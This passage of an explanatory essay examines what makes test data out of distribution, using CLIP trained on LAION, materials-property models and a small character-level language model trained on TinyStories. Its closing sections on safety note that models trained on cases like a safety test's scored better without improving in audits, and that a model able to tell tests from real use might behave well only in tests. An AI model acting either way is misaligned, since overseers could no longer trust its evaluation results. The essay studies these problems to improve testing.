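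They trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these images and used the rest to compare and check them. The best classifier for photographs was a fine-tuned version of CLIP itself. The best one for renditions estimates a density ratio, the same quantity that matters when judging a single input. They set both thresholds high enough that 98% of the images selected from a validation set were correct. At that setting, the photograph classifier found only 41% of the photographs, but keeping wrong images out of the collection mattered more than finding every photograph.

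With strict thresholds, at least 7.9% of the LAION images (about 16 million) were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet images. With ordinary thresholds, the LAION estimate was 13.9%. Sketch benchmarks were therefore close to a new domain for older classifiers trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural, the 57 million images that the classifier had identified as photographs, and on other sets of the same size. Some of these included images from LAION-Rendition, the collection of 16 million renditions. The test sets needed cleaning too, because in several of them at least 5% of the images came from the wrong domain. These are the average accuracies on the cleaned test sets:

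| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The photographs can't have been poor training data in general, since the model trained on them did best on other photographs. Replacing some of the photographs with renditions restored the lost accuracy. The loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests it would persist in larger ones. However, nobody has repeated the experiment at the full size of LAION.

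Some ability carried over from photographs to renditions, but 17.8% may overstate how much. Of the images the classifier selected as photographs, 98% were correct in the validation set and 95% in a final test set. So between one and three million of the 57 million "photographs" may be something else, including some renditions.

A model trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The paper is inconsistent about the best mixture. Its text recommends a ratio of renditions to photographs between 1:3 and 1:1, while a figure caption recommends one between 1:1 and 3:1, so the two ranges overlap only at equal numbers.

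### A familiar kind of image from a different distribution

If a benchmark consists entirely of renditions and LAION is 14% renditions, the total variation distance between them is at least 0.86. Farquhar and Gal criticize a definition under which any difference in distribution makes a test set out of distribution. By that definition, the benchmark is far out of distribution for CLIP, even though CLIP had millions of similar images to learn from.

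This matters because a model's average loss limits its loss on every part of the training distribution. Suppose the training distribution is a mixture in which renditions have weight $\lambda$. If losses can't be negative, then

$$L_{\text{pop}}=\lambda L_{\text{rendition}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{other}}\ge\lambda L_{\text{rendition}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad L_{\text{rendition}}\le\frac{L_{\text{pop}}}{\lambda}$$

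If renditions make up 7.9% of such a mixture, a classifier that is wrong on 2% of the mixture can be wrong on at most about 25% of the renditions. If they make up 0.4%, as in ImageNet, the bound is 500%, which is useless. So the guarantee for a part of the training distribution weakens as that part gets smaller, and there is no guarantee for a kind of input that is missing from training.

The bound applies only to renditions distributed like those in the training data. LAION's renditions, already a small part of the dataset, may be mostly logos and cartoons, for example, with few pencil sketches. Whether a benchmark of pencil sketches counts as familiar would then depend on how finely we divide renditions into types.

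### Leaving out an element

A benchmark can also differ less from the training data than its makers intended, even if they know exactly what is in the training set. Materials scientists use machine learning to predict the properties of compounds that nobody has made yet. To simulate this, they may hold out every compound containing a certain element, such as magnesium, and test the model on those. This test seems demanding because the training set has no examples of how magnesium bonds.

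Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests of this kind on three databases of simulated materials. They held out elements, rows and columns of the periodic table, and types of crystal symmetry. The main task was to predict formation energy, the energy a compound releases or absorbs as it forms from its elements. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the test set's average.

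Most of these tests were easy. In one database, a neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85% of the held-out elements, and a much simpler method based on decision trees did so for 68%. The main exceptions were nonmetals such as hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For hydrogen and oxygen compounds, ALIGNN's predictions were consistently too high, though it still ranked the compounds fairly well.

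These models can handle a missing element because their input describes each atom by properties such as the element's position in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons, not just by name. An unseen element may then resemble several familiar ones. A language model that was given text descriptions of the crystals, with each element as a separate symbol, did worst in most of these tests, although it did well on randomly held-out compounds. Whether a compound is outside the training distribution can therefore depend on how it is represented.

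Li and colleagues identified which compounds were really new to a model by compressing its internal representation of each material into a two-dimensional map and estimating how densely the training data covered each part of the map. They call a test set statistically out-of-distribution (OOD) if some attribute has a different distribution than in the training set, and representationally OOD if its examples lie outside the region the training data cover.

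All of Li and colleagues' tests were statistically out-of-distribution, but in many of them, most of the test compounds were inside the region covered by the training data. For magnesium, 76% of the held-out compounds were inside it, compared with 13% for oxygen. In another test, models trained on compounds of up to four elements predicted the energies of compounds with five or more. Other researchers had presented success on this task as an emergent ability of large models. However, 92% of the test compounds were in the covered region, and the model's error on them was lower than on ordinary held-out compounds.

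More training data steadily reduced the error on compounds with five or more elements. But when fluorine compounds were held out of training, increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 compounds made predictions for them worse. For hydrogen, going from 10,000 to a million training compounds increased the error fivefold in the largest database. The added compounds contained no hydrogen, and some of what the model learned from them was wrong for compounds that did.

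The map is only a rough guide, since it reduces many dimensions to two and the researchers had to choose a cutoff. It also relies on the model's representation. A new compound may be placed among familiar ones because the representation leaves out what is new about it, much as the network in the previous section gave dogs the same features as cats. Still, the map separated good predictions from bad ones. Among the held-out hydrogen compounds in the largest database, 13% were inside the covered region, and the model scored 0.8 on those alone.

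### Held-out groups that were no harder

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, November 2026) presents a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar materials. Each of its fifteen rules divides a dataset into two groups, such as compounds with and without oxygen. A network trains on the larger group, and the smaller one counts as out of distribution. Using the rules with five prediction tasks and four types of network gave 264 usable combinations.

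The networks did worse on the supposedly out-of-distribution (OOD) group in only 153 of the 264 cases. Yu and colleagues conclude that a split based on a rule is "not automatically OOD". One of their datasets contains only perovskites, crystals built on a single chemical template, so any crystal held out still has many similar ones in the training set. Highly symmetric crystals were also misleading, because in several combinations their average composition was closer to that of the training set than a random training sample's was.

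Fifteen detectors were then used to identify the held-out materials from the networks' internal representations. On average, the best detector had a 0.531 probability of ranking a random held-out material as stranger than a random familiar one, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. For three of the five tasks, even a classifier trained on labeled examples of both groups did no better than chance.

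One of those tasks was to predict how well a material resists compression. Yu and colleagues suggest that this depends mainly on averages such as density and bond stiffness, so the network can discard the details of composition that distinguish the groups. That is plausible, but it is surprising that no usable trace of the difference remained. The result was the same for the formation energy of perovskites, although networks in the earlier study had predicted formation energy badly for some held-out elements. Comparing the two studies directly would help to explain this discrepancy.

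The detectors did better the more the prediction error increased on the held-out materials. So if a detector finds nothing unusual about a test set, the network may handle the set well, or it may have discarded the information that would have revealed a difference from the training data.

### New strings, old parts

It is harder to say what would be out of distribution for a large language model. Suppose someone defines a "tolvet" as a hollow, striped teapot made of ice and asks what will happen to one that stands in the sun all afternoon. The question is almost certainly new, but a good model will answer that the tolvet melts, because its training data contains many examples of each of the concepts involved.

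With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible strings of twenty tokens, and a training set of 100 trillion tokens contains at most $10^{14}$ of them. A useful criterion for being in distribution can't require the whole prompt to occur in the training data, because almost every long prompt would then be out of distribution. It also has to require more than each token occurring there, since every prompt would meet that condition. It must therefore specify which combinations of familiar parts count as new.

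Developers also often don't disclose their training data to outsiders. Even with LAION, which anyone could inspect, researchers had to label thousands of images and train a classifier to find out how many drawings it contained.

In *At the Edge of Understanding* (June 2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues avoided both problems by training a small model on data they understood. The model had 25 million parameters, and they trained it from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote. Because a language model wrote the stories, the researchers expected them to contain practically no typos. They could therefore create out-of-distribution text by choosing a share of the words and adding one typo to each.

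The model reads one character at a time. Most language models split text into longer tokens, and a typo can change how a word is split, so it would be unclear whether such a model was reacting to the misspelling or to the unusual tokens. With single characters, every token in the misspelled text appeared in training, and only the combinations are new.

Suresh and colleagues measured the model's reaction with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. They trained it on the same clean stories. As the share of misspelled words rose, the number of features needed for the description increased almost linearly, until it was nearly 30% higher with a typo in every word. This suggests that being out of distribution was a matter of degree in this model.

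Suresh and colleagues also added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a newer model that reasons before it answers. They describe these questions as out of distribution too, but that is less convincing because the web is full of typos, and both models have probably trained on a lot of misspelled text. The lower scores show that typos reduce accuracy, but this could happen even if the models had often seen such typos in training.

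### Source, date, similarity or loss

For a large language model, a developer could judge a test set by where it came from, when people wrote it, how similar it looks to the model, or how well the model predicts it. These criteria can easily disagree. Here is how they might apply to a model trained on web pages up to the end of 2025:

| Test text | From a familiar source? | Written before 2026? | Similar in the model's representations? | Low loss? |
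|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 2026 answer on an old mathematics forum | Yes | No | Probably | Probably |
| A list of lottery numbers from 2020 | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| A 2024 letter from a private archive | No | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| One word repeated a thousand times | No | No date | Probably not | Yes |

The source is the easiest of these to record and often the easiest to explain. But the held-out magnesium compounds show that a category missing from the training set can still be mostly similar to it, and "the web" is broad enough to include both the photographs and the drawings in LAION.

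When a model's training data is undisclosed, outsiders may know only its cutoff date. Text written after that date is useful for testing because it can't have been in the training set. But some subjects hardly change, as the comparisons of web text by year showed, so a later date is weak evidence that the content is new.

Similarity in the model's representations is closer to what the developer wants to know, because a difference that doesn't appear in those representations is unlikely to change the model's answers. However, there are many ways to measure this similarity. Suresh and colleagues combined the number and rarity of active features with the autoencoder's error into a single score. On stories with typos in 20% of the words, they compared the score with two established measures of strangeness: entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's predictions are, and Mahalanobis distance,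 which measures how far a text's features are from the training average. The new score's correlation with each was below 0.09 in absolute value.

If all these measures captured how far a text is out of distribution, they should agree much more. The new score was still useful for choosing training examples. Fine-tuning on the stories it ranked as strangest made the model better at handling typos than fine-tuning on those it ranked as least strange, and choosing stories by this score worked better than choosing them by entropy or Mahalanobis distance. But this doesn't show that the score would be the best way to decide whether a benchmark is new.

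Loss measures what developers care about, but a high loss can mean that text is either unfamiliar or difficult to predict. Lottery numbers are unpredictable even after reading many old lists, while a word that has already occurred 900 times is easy to predict. Comparing the model with one trained on the right kind of text, as in the experiments with a separate model for each year, removes much of this problem but requires a second model.

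Some people call an input out of distribution whenever a normally sensible model responds to it badly. Under that definition, no model could generalize out of distribution, because any input it answered well would count as in distribution.

In the LAION experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a stronger check than any of these. They removed the suspected part of the training data, retrained the model and measured how much its score fell. This shows how much the score depends on that part without requiring a general definition of similarity. The check takes a lot of compute, and only someone with the training data can run it, but the developer of a large language model could at least try it on a smaller model.

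### Safety beyond the test cases

Whether a test resembles the training data matters a great deal when people rely on the test for safety. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that AI alignment, meaning ensuring that a system is trying to do what a human wants, depends on how behavior generalizes beyond the training data. Developers mostly align models by choosing training data, such as examples of good answers or people's preferences between two answers. But many different sets of network weights can fit the same data equally well. Some may compute their answers differently and so behave differently in new situations, and testing on familiar situations can't distinguish them.

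Even data that fully specify the intended behavior may not be enough, according to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues. They consider an accurate but complex solution and a simpler one that is slightly less accurate. In Bayesian learning with $n$ examples, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the simpler solution is approximately

$$\Delta\lambda\,\ln n-\Delta\ell\, n$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is how much more complex the accurate solution is and $\Delta\ell$ is how much lower its average loss is. The advantage of accuracy grows faster with $n$, so it eventually wins. But if $\Delta\lambda$ is 50 and $\Delta\ell$ is 0.01, the simpler solution is favored until there are about 54,500 examples. If the simpler solution is a shortcut that usually looks like good behavior, training could settle on it.

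This result is about Bayesian learning, and developers train neural networks differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a study of transformers on regression tasks in which training similarly moved first toward a simpler solution and later toward a more complex one. In that study, however, the simpler solution generalized and the more complex one memorized the training tasks. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the intended behavior is simpler than the alternatives.

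They also discuss the objection that trial and error may be enough, as it has been for most progress in machine learning. They reply that engineers built early steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics to prevent accidents at extreme pressures. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't show how far today's models are from the conditions in which they were tested.

A more direct counterargument is that broad training leaves fewer situations that are really new. *From Approximation to Emergence* accepts that a broad mixture can make many target domains "less exotic", because the model may already have seen similar language, code and reasoning. The image experiments support this, since training on a moderate share of renditions more than doubled CLIP's accuracy on them. But *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that the mixture is usually opaque, so it is hard to tell which situations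 it covers. A model can also seem robust just because a benchmark resembles its training data, as CLIP did on drawings.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar problem with a safety test. The test gave older Claude models fictional dilemmas in which they could misbehave. Training on similar cases improved the models' test scores but not their results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a task quite different from the test, reduced misbehavior on the test to about zero.

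A model can score equally well on a safety test after training on cases similar to those in the test or after training on advice. A good score after the first kind of training shows mainly that the model has learned to handle such cases, while after the second it shows that something the model learned carried over to a different situation. To interpret a safety score, readers therefore need to know what the model trained on as well as what the test contains.

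### When use differs from testing

A test can support a precise claim about inputs from the distribution behind it. If a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 prompts drawn at random from that distribution, we can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful answers there is below 0.1%. If people use the model differently, the failure rate in use can be higher by at most $\delta$, the total variation distance between the two distributions. (The same limit applied to how often a detector can flag inputs from another source.)

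Suppose 99% of real use resembles the test, but the other 1% is of a kind the test didn't include. The failure rate could then be as high as 1.1%, or 11,000 harmful answers in a million instead of 1,000. More tests of the same kind would lower the 0.1% bound from the original test, but not the 1% added by the untested use. The 1.1% is a worst case, and the model might handle the new kind of use well, but showing this would require evidence from tests that include it or from another source.

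The bound from the discussion of renditions applies to any kind of use that occurred in the test. If the overall failure rate is 0.1% and one kind of use made up 2% of the test prompts, the failure rate for that kind is at most 5% (0.1% divided by 0.02). A developer who needs a stronger guarantee should test that kind of use separately.

The value of $\delta$ is hard to estimate before release and may grow afterwards. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a model's outputs influence its users, who then adapt their prompts, so the model helps change the distribution of prompts it will receive. Some users also deliberately search for prompts that the developers didn't test. And a model that can tell tests from real use, a possibility raised in the online debate about true distributions, could behave well only in tests.

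Developers can collect some evidence about untested situations by holding out whole kinds of situation, as researchers did with renditions and chemical elements. For example, they could leave one kind of dilemma out of the safety training, test the model on it, and repeat this with other kinds. Each kind then counts as one example, like a hospital in a two-level sample. If the model passed on all of ten randomly chosen kinds, we could be 95% confident only that it would fail on fewer than about 26% of kinds. In practice, the choice isn't random, because developers can only hold out kinds they have thought of.
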